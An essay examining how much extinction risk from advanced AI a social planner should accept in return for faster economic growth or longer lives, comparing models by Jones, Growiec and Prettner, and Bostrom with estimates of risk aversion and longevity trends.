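Population growth offsets the extinction risk one for one. At an annual risk of 2% and growth of 10%, none of Jones's planners would start the AI, because g/δ is 5 and a life-year is already worth 6. If the AI also makes the population grow by 1% a year, the effective risk is 1% and the ratio is back to 10. A planner with γ = 2 then runs the AI for 4.5 years, at a total extinction risk of 8.6%. If the population growth rate exceeds the annual extinction risk, the planner never has a reason to stop. Faster consumption growth can't have that effect when utility is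 bounded, because v(c) eventually exceeds any finite g/δ.

In the one-time-risk model, the extinction risk is a single probability and the death rate is a rate per year, so adding them requires deciding how much future years count. But both scale the value of the whole future up or down. A 25% risk of extinction multiplies expected welfare by three-quarters at any level of consumption. Cutting the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5% multiplies welfare by four-thirds if consumption is constant, so the two changes cancel exactly.

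Extra consumption can only improve the years people already have. At γ = 2, average flow utility without AI is 6.5 out of a possible 7, so even infinite consumption can make each year only 7.7% better. An extra year of life adds its full utility, which is 6 or more. The summary of Jones's lecture for Markus' Academy (2023) describes this as a change from trading "lives vs consumption" to trading "lives vs lives".

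Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much existential risk a planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth after AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. They find that a planner with a realistic aversion to risk would spend heavily to reduce the danger, and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if the risk cannot be eliminated. They add that only unbounded utility can overturn this result. This agrees with Jones's findings when AI only increases wealth. But when AI also halves the death rate, Jones's planner with γ = 3 accepts a 26.5% risk despite having bounded utility, so unbounded utility is not the only exception.

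### Longer lives or more people?

The effective discount rate in the 2023 model leaves unclear who receives the benefit. Jones sets the difference between the discount rate and the birth rate, ρ − b, at 1%, but does not give the two rates separately. If ρ is 1% and there are no births, the model describes only the people alive today, and the 25% comes entirely from their longer lives. If ρ is 2% and births are 1% of the population each year, the population is stable without AI. Halving the death rate then makes the population grow by 0.5% a year forever, because births stay at 1% of a growing population.

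The total is the same in both cases, but in the second, some of it comes from people who would otherwise never have been born. With constant consumption, these extra births account for 40% of the welfare gain. If the AI left the number of births each year unchanged, the halved death rate would justify an extinction risk of 16.7% instead of 25%.

The rebuilt model of April 2024 avoids this problem by using separate discount rates for individuals and the planner. In an example Houlden reports from this version, AI brings a singularity and doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and people discount their own lives at 1% a year. The break-even risk is 25%. The calculation uses the same ratio as before, (1% + 0.5%)/(1% + 1%), but the first 1% in each sum is now each person's own discount rate, which does not depend on births.

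The planner's discounting of later generations also cancels out when consumption is constant, because it reduces welfare with and without AI by the same proportion. This is why the result for halved mortality holds "even if the social discount rate falls to zero", as Jones notes in his 2025 slides.

When consumption grows, longevity matters even more in the rebuilt model, because longer lives give ordinary growth more time to catch up. If the planner discounts later generations at 1%, as in one illustration above, 10% growth alone justifies a risk of 2.2% at γ = 2, while 10% growth with a halved death rate justifies 26.7%. At γ = 3, growth with the halved death rate justifies 25.4%, which agrees with the 25% in Jones's slides.

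## How fast does the value of extra consumption fall?

The case for longer lives over greater wealth has so far relied mostly on planners with a γ of 2 or 3. Economists who estimate γ often get lower values, some of them close to 1, where the ranking changes.

The table below covers a wider range of γ. Jones reports the figures for γ = 1.01, 2 and 3, except those for a lower death rate alone. The other entries are new calculations from equation (6) of his working paper, using his baseline of 2% ordinary growth, a 2% effective discount rate and a life-year worth 6 years of consumption.

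| Curvature | 10% growth alone | Singularity alone | Halved death rate alone | 10% growth and halved death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 28.3% | 57.2% |
| γ = 1.25 | 17.3% | 32.0% | 27.1% | 40.0% |
| γ = 1.5 | 10.3% | 16.7% | 26.5% | 33.7% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 25.4% | 26.5% |

The extinction risk worth accepting for growth falls by a factor of 18 from the top row to the bottom. The risk worth accepting for a halved death rate falls by only three percentage points, because an extra year of life keeps its full value at any γ.

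10% growth and a halved death rate justify the same risk, about 28%, when γ is roughly 1.08. Below that, the planner would accept more risk for the growth. The crossover is higher for larger gains in wealth, at about 1.23 for 30% growth and 1.3 for a singularity. Jones's finding therefore depends on some curvature, but much less than a γ of 2. At 1.5, a halved death rate still justifies more than twice the risk that 10% growth does.

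When γ is below 1, greater wealth justifies much more risk than longer lives do. At γ = 0.9, 10% growth alone justifies a 56% risk of extinction, while the halved death rate justifies 29%. At γ = 0.8 or less, flow utility under 10% growth eventually grows at least as fast as the planner discounts it, so total welfare is infinite and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

### Why Growiec and Prettner's planner is so much more cautious

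In the April 2026 revision of their paper, Growiec and Prettner try four values of γ, which they write as θ: 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2. In their model, consumption grows 1.75% a year without AI and 5% to 40% a year with it. They reason that once machines can do all the work, output can grow about as fast as the stock of computing hardware. Their discount rates range from 0.2% to 5%.

In one of their scenarios, the AI either has goals that conflict with human flourishing and everyone dies at once, or it serves people well and fast growth continues forever. The AI does not make anyone live longer. The highest probability of extinction that their planner would tolerate is Jones's δ*.

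The second column of the next table gives their results for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. The last two columns are calculations from their formulas, explained below.

| Curvature | Tolerated extinction risk | Value of a life-year their numbers imply | Tolerated risk if a life-year is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.7 | any risk short of certainty | 3 | any risk short of certainty |
| γ = 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
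| γ = 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| γ = 2 | 0.00115% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

Growiec and Prettner treat γ = 1.5 as the realistic case and emphasize the 0.28% figure. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, but their table and summary of results both give 0.28%.) They also consider a case in which extinction is certain but people enjoy fast growth until then. The planner would accept AI only if extinction were at least 42 years away with log utility, 196 years at γ = 1.5 and 379 years at γ = 2.

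The fall from 45% to 0.28% is far steeper than anything in Jones's results, mostly because the two models set utility to zero at different consumption levels. Jones sets the constant in the utility formula so that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a consumption level of 1, which they interpret as bare subsistence. The risks tolerated in their model imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount, which would mean that subsistence costs around a dollar a year.

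With log utility this hardly matters, because a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption, within a factor of two of Jones's 6. But when γ is 2, the same zero point makes a year of life worth 47,000 years of consumption. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is nearly $1.9 billion, compared with Jones's $250,000. A planner who values life this highly will accept almost no risk to it in exchange for more wealth.

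If a life-year is worth 6 and the rest of their baseline is unchanged, the planner would tolerate a 16% risk at γ = 1.5 instead of 0.28%. So their paper is weak evidence that a realistic γ rules out all but tiny risks. Their estimates of what society should pay for safety are less sensitive to the value of a life-year, though they cover only log utility. In that case, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, or 80% if a life-year is worth 6.

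In their results, the effect of patience also depends on γ. With log utility, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the tolerated risk from 34% to 88%, because growth keeps adding welfare in the distant future and a patient planner counts more of it. At γ = 2, the same change lowers the tolerated risk from 0.0013% to 0.0002%. People will eventually get close to the ceiling on utility with or without AI, so a patient planner gains little from reaching it sooner and puts more weight on the long future that extinction would end.

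Growiec and Prettner explain why they leave out longer lives. AI might reduce other threats to humanity, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and they describe this as equivalent to Jones's reduction in mortality. They set it aside because the background risk of extinction is so small compared with the risk from AI. But the two effects differ in size. Growiec and Prettner put humanity's life expectancy under natural risks alone at a few hundred thousand years or more, and suggest that nuclear and biological weapons might divide it by 10 or 100. The annual risk would still be well below 0.1%, whereas AI in Jones's model lowers an ordinary death rate of 1% a year.

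Including longer lives would greatly change their main result. If one percentage point of their 3% discount rate reflects ordinary deaths and AI halves the death rate, the planner with γ = 1.5 would tolerate a risk of about 17% instead of 0.28%, even with their very high value of life.

### One parameter with several jobs

γ measures risk aversion and also determines how evenly people want to spread consumption over their lives, because someone for whom extra dollars lose value quickly will not want to be poor now and rich later. In these models, the same γ determines how much extinction risk humanity should accept. As a caveat to all their numbers, Growiec and Prettner write that it is "not obvious" how people's saving habits relate to their caution about existential risk, and they call using one parameter for both "uncharted territory".

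They suggest that future work use Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, a more general formula with separate parameters for risk and time. The warning also applies to Jones, since he uses the same kind of utility function. The evidence on γ is also hard to use, because different studies measure different parts of what γ does.

### Estimates from work, saving and insurance

Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, studied how working hours change with pay. A 1% wage rise gives people a reason to work longer, because each hour earns 1% more. But it also makes them richer, and when consumption rises by 1%, each extra dollar is worth γ percent less to them. For someone who lives entirely on wages, these effects cancel when γ is 1. If γ were much higher, people would cut their hours sharply after a raise, but studies of working hours do not find this.

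γ could be somewhat higher for two reasons. First, a raise increases total income by a smaller percentage for people who also have income from savings. In the United States, where income from capital is about half as large as income from work, γ would be 1.5 if hours did not respond to wages at all. Second, spending may make work more bearable, so people might keep working long hours even if extra money had lost much of its value to them. Chetty puts a limit on the size of this effect by showing that people cut their spending by less than 10% when they lose their jobs.

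Chetty applied the method to 33 sets of published estimates. The resulting values of γ ranged from 0.15 to 1.78 and averaged 0.71. Allowing for the link between spending and work raised the average to 0.97. For γ to be above 2, wage increases would have to reduce working hours more than in any of the 33 sets. Growiec and Prettner cite Chetty in support of their γ of 1.5, which is within his range but about 50% higher than his adjusted average.

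People's financial choices suggest higher values. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) combines 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that relate people's consumption over time to the returns on their investments. It finds strong publication bias, meaning researchers are more likely to publish large, statistically significant estimates than small or negative ones. After correcting for this bias, the paper estimates average risk aversion at 1 in economics research and between 2 and 7 in finance research, which deals mostly with asset prices.

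Their earlier draft, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), estimates that the bias had exaggerated the published values about sevenfold. They also collected 446 values that economists had chosen for their models. The most common choice was 10, although the most common estimate was 1. Jones's values of 2 and 3 are low compared with 10.

Elminejad and colleagues caution against treating an average of 1 as support for log utility. Log utility also requires an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1, which measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another when interest rates change. An earlier analysis by Havranek put this elasticity at about one-third. In the standard formula the elasticity is 1/γ, so γ would be about 3. 10% growth then justifies an extinction risk of 36% if the planner takes γ from people's choices about risk, but 1.9%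 if the planner takes it from their choices about time.

Governments also need a value for γ to decide how much weight to give future costs and benefits. If people will be richer in the future, a dollar will be worth less to them, and γ determines how much less. *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (Groom and Maddison, 2018) estimates γ from income tax schedules, saving, consumer demand and insurance. The four methods gave similar results, with a central estimate of 1.5. The confidence interval excluded 1, the value in official British guidance at the time.

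Different methods do not always agree. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024) asked people to make hypothetical choices and estimated curvature separately for risk, time, generosity to others, and inequality between rich and poor families. The median estimates ranged from 0.6 to 13.2.

The next table puts some of these estimates into Jones's equation.

| Estimate | γ | 10% growth alone | Halved death rate alone |
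|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours (Chetty) | 0.97 | 41% | 29% |
| Risk, economics research (Elminejad and colleagues) | 1 | 36% | 28% |
| British estimates (Groom and Maddison) | 1.5 | 10% | 26% |
| Risk, finance research (Elminejad and colleagues) | 2 to 7 | 4.9% to 0.3% | 26% to 25% |
| Time, from an elasticity of one-third (Elminejad and colleagues) | 3 | 1.9% | 25% |

In the first two rows, growth outweighs longer lives, so the evidence does not settle the ranking. Still, the ranking of longer lives above growth is more secure than the 4.9% figure. The ranking requires γ to be above about 1.1, whereas the risk that growth justifies falls from 10% to 4.9% as γ rises from 1.5 to 2, and few of these methods could reliably distinguish those two values.

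### What richer people pay for safety

Jones's planner has to weigh how much better a year of life becomes as people get richer against the loss of the whole year. Data on what people of different incomes pay for small reductions in their risk of death are more relevant to this comparison than data on saving or insurance, because the methods that use saving and insurance data were not designed to measure the trade-off between consumption and being alive.

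In dollars, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c), its total utility divided by the utility of one more dollar. If consumption rises by 1%, total utility rises by 1/v percent and the utility of another dollar falls by γ percent. The dollar value of a life-year therefore rises by

γ + 1/v percent

If consumption rises in line with income and v is 6, the income elasticity of the value of life is about 1.2 under log utility, 2.2 when γ is 2 and 3.2 when γ is 3.

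These elasticities imply very different behavior. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth $50,000 to someone who consumes $20,000 a year and just over $1 million to someone who consumes $80,000. The second person would pay 21 times as much for the same reduction in risk, despite consuming only four times as much. Under log utility, the second person would pay five times as much. A large study of wages in dangerous jobs ought to be able to distinguish a ratio of 21 from a ratio of five.

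Louis Kaplow used this connection in a 2005 paper on the value of a statistical life and risk aversion. As Chetty summarizes the argument, the rich would pay much more to save their lives if the value of other consumption fell quickly with wealth, so estimates of how fast those payments rise limit how high γ can be. A high γ taken from financial markets must also be consistent with these estimates. At γ = 7, for example, the value of a life-year would have to rise by more than 7% for each 1% rise in income.

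The same formula converts the crossover points into income elasticities, which researchers could measure. For longer lives to outweigh 10% growth, γ must be above about 1.08, so the income elasticity must be above about 1.24. For longer lives to outweigh a singularity, the elasticity must be above about 1.47. The table shows what three possible measurements would mean for Jones's planner.

| Income elasticity of the value of a life-year | Implied γ | 10% growth alone | Halved death rate alone |
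|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 80% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 14% | 27% |
| 2.17 | 2 | 4.9% | 26% |

An elasticity of 1 would be especially damaging to the case for caution about wealth. If payments for safety rose in proportion to income, v would stay at 6 however rich people became. Each extra 1% of consumption would keep making life one-sixth of 1% better. Utility would then grow without limit, with a tenfold rise in consumption making a year 47% better and a millionfold rise making it ten times as good.

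This test also has weaknesses. Comparing rich and poor people assumes that they have the same tastes, but people who take dangerous jobs may care less about danger than others with the same income. Comparisons over time require separating the effect of income from the effects of changes in health, insurance and safety rules.

### Lives that count as worse than death

The utility formula can also be checked at incomes well below the American average, where billions of people have lived, and it does badly there when γ = 2. Flow utility is then 7 − 1/c, with c measured as a multiple of $40,000, so it reaches zero at one-seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. A planner using this formula counts a year lived on less than that as worse than no life.

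The value of a life-year becomes implausible even earlier. At γ = 2, it falls below 1, the minimum according to Rosen's argument, at about $11,400.

| Curvature | Yearly consumption at which life is worth nothing | Yearly consumption at which a life-year is worth one year's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log) | $100 | $270 |
| γ = 1.25 | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| γ = 1.5 | $2,500 | $5,600 |
| γ = 2 | $5,700 | $11,400 |
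| γ = 3 | $11,100 | $19,200 |

Jones puts consumption in the least developed countries at one-fiftieth of the American average, or about $800 a year. At γ = 2, a year at that level has a flow utility of −43, so it would take about seven years of an average American's life, at 6 each, to make up for it. Jones adds that conditions in those countries are similar to those of most people through most of history, so the planner would also have to regard most of human history as bad. People in poor countries go to great lengths to stay alive, which is good evidence that the formula is wrong about them.

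If a life-year in the United States is worth 6 and life on $800 a year is worth living, γ cannot be much above 1.2. At 1.2, 10% growth would justify an extinction risk of 20%, a halved death rate 27%, and a singularity 38%. Longer lives would therefore still be worth more than fast growth, but less than the infinite wealth of a singularity.

Growiec and Prettner avoid negative utility by setting utility to zero at subsistence, which is why their values of life are so high. With a constant γ of 2, an economist has to accept either negative utility or very high values of life. Setting utility to zero at $800 a year would make a year of an average American's life worth 49 years of consumption, or about $2 million, which is eight times what Jones infers from American safety policy.

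Everyone in Jones's calculation starts at the American average and becomes richer, so his break-even risks do not use the implausible part of the curve. The problem becomes serious if the planner chooses for the whole world. At γ = 2, people who now consume less than about $6,900 a year would accept more risk for 10% growth than for a halved death rate, assuming that their consumption would otherwise grow at 2%. For a singularity, the threshold is about $9,800. This is partly because the poor have more to gain from money, and partly because the formula treats their extra years as barely worth having.

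### Consumption far above today's

Economists use a constant γ because it keeps the algebra simple, but the value of extra money need not fall at the same rate for a subsistence farmer, an average American and someone a thousand times richer than that American. The failure at low incomes suggests that γ may be close to 1 for the poor even if it is higher for Americans, and it could change again at incomes higher than anyone has yet had.

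The closer utility is to logarithmic, the more the result depends on incomes far above today's. With log utility (γ = 1), 74% of the welfare that 10% growth adds comes after the first fifty years, by which time people already consume about 150 times as much as today. With γ = 2, the share is only 20%.

The next table shows what happens if γ changes once, when consumption reaches ten times today's American average. Some people already spend that much, $400,000 a year, so researchers could in principle study their choices. At 10% growth, the average person would reach it in 23 years.

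| γ below ten times today's consumption | γ above it | 10% growth alone | Singularity alone | Halved death rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36% | any risk short of certainty | 28% |
| 1 | 2 | 17% | 25% | 28% |
| 2 | 1 | 8% | any risk short of certainty | 26% |
| 2 | 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 26% |

In the second row, people value money as the log planner does until they are ten times richer than today's average American, so every estimate of γ from people with ordinary incomes would be 1. Longer lives would still outweigh both growth and a singularity, because money loses value faster above that threshold. Chetty's low estimates therefore can't overturn Jones's finding without a further assumption about the very rich.

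The third row is the reverse. Evidence from ordinary incomes would support Jones's γ of 2, and 10% growth would justify a risk of only 8%. But a singularity would justify any risk short of certain extinction, because log utility has no limit. The result for a singularity therefore depends entirely on a part of the curve that nobody can observe, which makes it less reliable than the comparison with 10% growth.

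Philip Trammell objects to the ceiling because people in the future will be able to buy things that do not exist yet. His objection is a reason to think that extra consumption keeps more of its value than present behavior suggests, because every method described above observes people choosing among the goods of their own time. Someone in 1900 might have had little use for a second fortune because no amount of money could buy antibiotics or air travel. A study of that person's choices would have shown that money lost its value quickly, but would have been a poor guide to what their grandchildren could do with the same amount.

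Long-run data on working hours count slightly against Trammell's argument. If new products had kept money valuable as wages rose over the past century, people would have had less reason to cut their hours, and the long-run trend should give a lower γ than shorter studies do. Chetty finds that it gives a slightly higher one, because hours have fallen as wages have risen. This evidence is weak because taxes, pensions and the kinds of work people do also changed, and some new products, such as television, made free time more attractive.

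New products also help the case for AI only to the extent that they would not have arrived without it. A singularity that raised the ceiling from 7 to 8 justified a 19% risk of extinction if only AI could raise it. If ordinary progress would bring the same products fifty years later, adding 1 to the utility of every year from then on, the singularity would justify a 14% risk.

Both figures are below the 26% for a halved death rate. To match that through new products alone, without ordinary progress, a singularity would have to raise the value of the best possible year from 7 to about 8.8. Life would then be 25% better than unlimited money could make it with today's goods.

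## How large must the longevity gain be?

All the figures for longer lives so far are based on AI cutting the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%. The table shows the results of equation (6) in Jones's working paper for other death rates, with γ = 2.

| Death rate with AI | Life expectancy | Break-even risk, lower death rate alone | Break-even risk, 10% growth as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 100 years | 0% | 4.9% |
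| 0.9% | 111 years | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| 0.75% | 133 years | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 0.25% | 400 years | 38.6% | 41.0% |
| 0% | no limit | 51.3% | 53.0% |

The break-even risk rises almost linearly as the death rate falls, by nearly five percentage points for each tenth of a percentage point. Each extra year of life expectancy therefore adds less as lives get longer. Going from 133 years to 200 adds 12 points to the break-even risk, and so does going from 200 to 400. Even eliminating all ordinary death justifies a risk of only 53%, because the planner still discounts the future at 1% a year. At that rate, an endless life counts as 100 years, and the present life expectancy of 100 years counts as 50.

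At the other end of the table, a small gain in longevity matches a large gain in wealth. Lowering the death rate to about 0.91% (a life expectancy of 110 years) justifies as much risk as 10% growth does, and lowering it to about 0.86% (116 years) justifies as much as a singularity does. With a γ of 1.5, the death rate has to fall further, to about 0.81% (124 years), to match 10% growth.

### If the medicine comes late

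Jones assumes that the death rate falls as soon as society adopts the AI. If growth jumps to 10% and humanity faces the whole extinction risk immediately, but the halving of the death rate comes 20 years later, the break-even risk drops from 29.0% to 22.6%. It drops to 15.5% with a 50-year delay and 9.1% with a 100-year delay.

At the planner's 2% discount rate, delaying a benefit by twenty years reduces its value by only about a third.

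Some delay is hard to avoid. Bostrom points out that with AI systems just short of superintelligence, new treatments still have to pass long clinical trials and then take longer to reach enough people to change world death rates. A more capable AI might shorten both steps. But a drug that people take at 40 to avoid dying at 80 can't show its full effect for decades, unless doctors rely on early signs that it works.

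### A death rate that rises with age

Jones's model has a constant death rate, so nobody ages. A 90-year-old is as likely to reach the next birthday as a 20-year-old, and both can expect another 100 years. When medicine prevents a death at any age, the person gains another full life expectancy, which is why halving the death rate doubles life expectancy.

Real people who escape one cause of death at 85 soon die of another. Adult death rates double with roughly every eight years of age, a pattern that the actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. If AI halved the death rate at every age, a 68-year-old would have the death rate that a 60-year-old has now. Life expectancy would rise by about eight years, from 80 to 88, rather than doubling to 160.

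Reaching 160 this way would require death rates at every age to halve ten times, to about a thousandth of their present level.

A second example in Jones's paper gives a quick way to value the eight years. He imagines a world where the same number of people are born each year, everyone lives for exactly the same number of years, and the planner does not discount. Total welfare is then proportional to the length of a life. If AI doubles that length, the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%. For any other gain the rule is

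δ* = 1 − (life expectancy without AI) / (life expectancy with AI)

Without discounting, extending life from 80 years to 88 justifies an extinction risk of 1 − 80/88, or about 9%. Discounting lowers this figure because the added years come at the end of life. At the 1% rate that people apply to their own lives in the rebuilt model, the eight years justify a risk of about 6%, compared with 25% for halving a constant death rate.

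The same conversion works for the table at the start of this section. In a population of stable size, the overall death rate is one divided by life expectancy, so 80 years corresponds to 1.25% a year and 88 years to 1.14%. Halving the death rate at every age therefore cuts the overall rate by only about a tenth. This is closest to the table's 0.9% row, where growth and longer lives together justify a risk of 9.7% and each contributes about half. If the halving came 20 years late, the justified risk would be about 8%.

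So whether longer lives outweigh greater wealth depends on what "halving the death rate" means. It also depends on whose lives the planner is considering, because someone already alive cares about the years that remain. The next table assumes that death rates double every eight years and that people now live to 80 on average. Each column is for one person with γ = 2 who consumes today's American average, whose consumption would otherwise grow at 2% a year, and who discounts the future at 1% a year. For simplicity, each person lives exactly the expected number of years.

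| | Newborn | Aged 40 | Aged 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected years left today | 80 | 41 | 10 |
| Expected years left if death rates halve at every age | 88 | 48.5 | 14.6 |
| Break-even risk, 10% growth alone | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| Break-even risk, singularity alone | 8% | 10% | 13% |
| Break-even risk, halved death rates alone | 6% | 13% | 31% |

For the newborn, eight more years of life are worth about as much as 10% growth and less than a singularity. For the 40-year-old, they are worth twice as much as the growth. The 80-year-old gains fewer than five years, but that adds almost half to the ten years they have left, and it justifies a much larger gamble. Longer lives are still clearly worth more than faster growth to people well into adulthood. The two benefits are nearly equal for people at the start of their lives, who are mostly the people a planner concerned with later generations would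 be choosing for.

### Slower ageing

Medicine could also change how quickly death rates rise with age. Suppose ageing slowed by half from the age of 30, so that death rates doubled every 16 years instead of every eight. A 30-year-old's remaining life expectancy would rise from about 50 years to 86. If ageing stopped at 30, the death rate would stay at about 0.06% a year and remaining life expectancy would be more than 1,500 years. The table compares these changes, with consumption held constant.

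| What AI does for a 30-year-old | Expected years left | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 1% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | – | – |
| Halves death rates at every age | 58 | 13% | 10% |
| Halves the speed of ageing | 86 | 41% | 30% |
| Stops ageing | about 1,560 | 97% | 58% |

Jones's 25% lies between the second and third rows, closer to the third. His halved death rate is therefore much closer in value to a treatment that slows ageing by nearly half than to a cure for half of all fatal diseases. Yet the examples he gives of what AI might achieve are cures for cancer and heart disease. Curing both would add only about eight years, even if they caused half of all deaths at every age.

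### How far lives could lengthen

The demographic evidence is mostly about the first kind of progress. In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), S. Jay Olshansky and three other researchers examined trends from 1990 to 2019 in the countries where people live longest, along with Hong Kong and the United States. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains in life expectancy slowed almost everywhere, but not in South Korea or Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, which has the longest-lived population, the researchers expected only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach 100.

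According to Lifespan Research Institute's *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, a "radical" rise in life expectancy meant about 0.3 years per calendar year. That is modest by the standards of growth-versus-extinction models. At that pace, life expectancy would take 27 years to rise by eight years, and more than 260 years to double from 80 to 160.

In a study described in Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* (2025), life expectancy rose by two and a half to three and a half months per birth year for people born between 1939 and 2000, compared with five and a half months for earlier cohorts. One of the researchers explains in La Follette School of Public Affairs' *New research reveals longevity gains slowing, life expectancy of 100 unlikely* that the earlier, faster gains came largely from saving infants and children. Few such deaths remain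 to prevent, which explains part of the slowdown.

Life expectancy has risen very little at the oldest ages. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That’s Good* (2026) estimates that world life expectancy at age 100 rose by just 0.4 years between 1950 and 2023, but warns that data on centenarians are poor. The eight-year pattern implies that halving death rates at every age over that period would have given a centenarian about two more years.

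Not all of the evidence points to a limit. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) tracked life expectancy in 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. Average gains roughly halved, from about 100 days a year to 55 for men and from 72 to 35 for women. But the regions with the highest life expectancy kept gaining at a nearly constant rate, about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. Bonnet and colleagues link the wider slowdown to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which are partly avoidable, as results in healthier regions show.

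If the leading regions kept up that pace, men there would gain eight years in under four decades without advanced AI. This affects the break-even risk because Jones compares AI with a world that has ordinary economic growth but no ordinary medical progress, so the death rate stays at 1% forever. If medicine would halve that rate 50 years from now anyway, then with γ = 2, an AI that brought 10% growth and halved the death rate immediately would justify a risk of 19.8% instead of 29.0%.

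Olshansky and his co-authors conclude that radical life extension remains implausible "until it becomes possible to modulate the biological rate of ageing" (quoted in Medical Brief). They are hopeful about research that aims to do so. In Flood's university press release, *Life Expectancy Growth Slows, Focus Turns to Healthier Aging*, Olshansky calls the present limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall".

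Advocates of life extension start from that condition. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* replies that past medicine treated the diseases of old age but not ageing itself, so its record is a poor guide to treatments that target the causes of ageing. The post concedes that no such treatment is yet in wide use and that nobody knows how well the first ones will work.

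An older argument is that a first success would lead to larger ones. de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, describes a radio debate in which the biologist David Sinclair said that medicine could increase lifespan only modestly, by perhaps 30%. His opponent, the bioethicist Leon Kass, replied that modest successes in science often lead to results well beyond what anyone expected, and de Grey agrees with Kass. "Escape velocity" is the point at which treatments improve faster than their users age. By the ratio above, even Sinclair's 30% would justify an extinction risk of 23%, so the case for longevity doesn't depend on reaching escape velocity. But medicine would have to slow ageing, because a 30% increase through lower death rates alone would mean cutting death rates at every age to an eighth of today's level.

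The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Trends from 1990 to 2019 can show what curing one disease at a time achieves, and they are evidence against treating a doubled lifespan as a likely result of better medicine. They reveal almost nothing about drugs that slow ageing, because people were not taking any that worked. Whether AI would find such drugs depends on biology and cannot be determined from demographic data or an economic model.

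### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would succeed. He asks when launching it would raise the life expectancy of the people now alive, whose interests are the only ones he counts in this paper. In his simplest case there are two options, to launch immediately or never to launch. Never launching leaves the average person with 40 more years. A launch kills everyone at once with probability x, and otherwise gives people 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

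(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds as long as x is below 97%.

Both numbers are rough. Bostrom gets the 40 by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding the result. He gets the 1,400 by assuming that people keep the 0.07% death rate of healthy young adults for life. He puts the actual rate for people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries at 0.05% to 0.08%, with most deaths due to external causes such as accidents.

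The figure therefore describes a world without ageing but with today's accidents. Bostrom considers it conservative, since superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. The result depends almost entirely on stopping ageing, and the rest of the calculation could be off by a factor of three without changing it much. Annual death rates from 0.05% to 0.08% give life expectancies from 2,000 down to 1,250 years, and break-even risks from 98% down to 97%. Even a life expectancy of 400 years would give a break-even risk of 90%.

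Bostrom also considers a much smaller gain, from 40 remaining years to 60, which he suggests might happen if the underlying processes of ageing remained untreated. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%. But 20 extra years would still be a large gain from medicine that doesn't treat ageing itself. Death rates double with every eight years of age, so gaining 20 years would require cutting them to less than a fifth of their present level at every age.

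The justified risk also depends on initial life expectancy. Twenty extra years justify a 33% risk for someone who expects 40 years, a 20% risk for someone who expects 80, and a 17% risk for someone who expects 100, as people in Jones's model do. Part of the gap between the two papers comes from their different starting life expectancies.

Bostrom's general rule is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates without and with superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life in each case. This is close to the limit that Jones's break-even risk approaches at very high γ, 1 − (ρ − b + m_AI)/(ρ − b + m₀).

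In the limit of very high γ, setting ρ − b to zero removes discounting and leaves 1 − m_AI/m₀. This is Bostrom's rule when the quality of life does not change. The two agree because extra consumption is worthless in that limit, so a year of life is as good after AI as before. The same formula therefore gives both the 97% and the 25%. Bostrom's 97% is higher because he assumes a much larger fall in the death rate, from 2.5% to 0.07%, and his simplest case has no discounting.

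Bostrom's formula uses the quality ratio q₁/q₀ where Jones's uses flow utility. With γ = 2, infinite consumption raises the utility of a year from 6 to 7, a ratio of 1.17. Bostrom tries ratios of 2 and 10, which are meant to cover restored health as well as wealth. The ratio matters much less when the gain in lifespan is enormous than when it is small. If life after AI were twice as good, 60 years would justify a risk of 67% instead of 33%, while 1,400 years would justify 98.6% instead of 97.1%.

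### If each added year is worth less

In Jones's model, each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, but a person's 150th year counts for as much as the 50th, apart from discounting and any change in consumption. Bostrom doubts that most people see their lives this way. Ten more years probably seem more desirable to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390.

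Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. Someone who valued every year equally would be indifferent, and would take the bet if heads also paid $10,000. He suspects that many people would refuse even with the prize.

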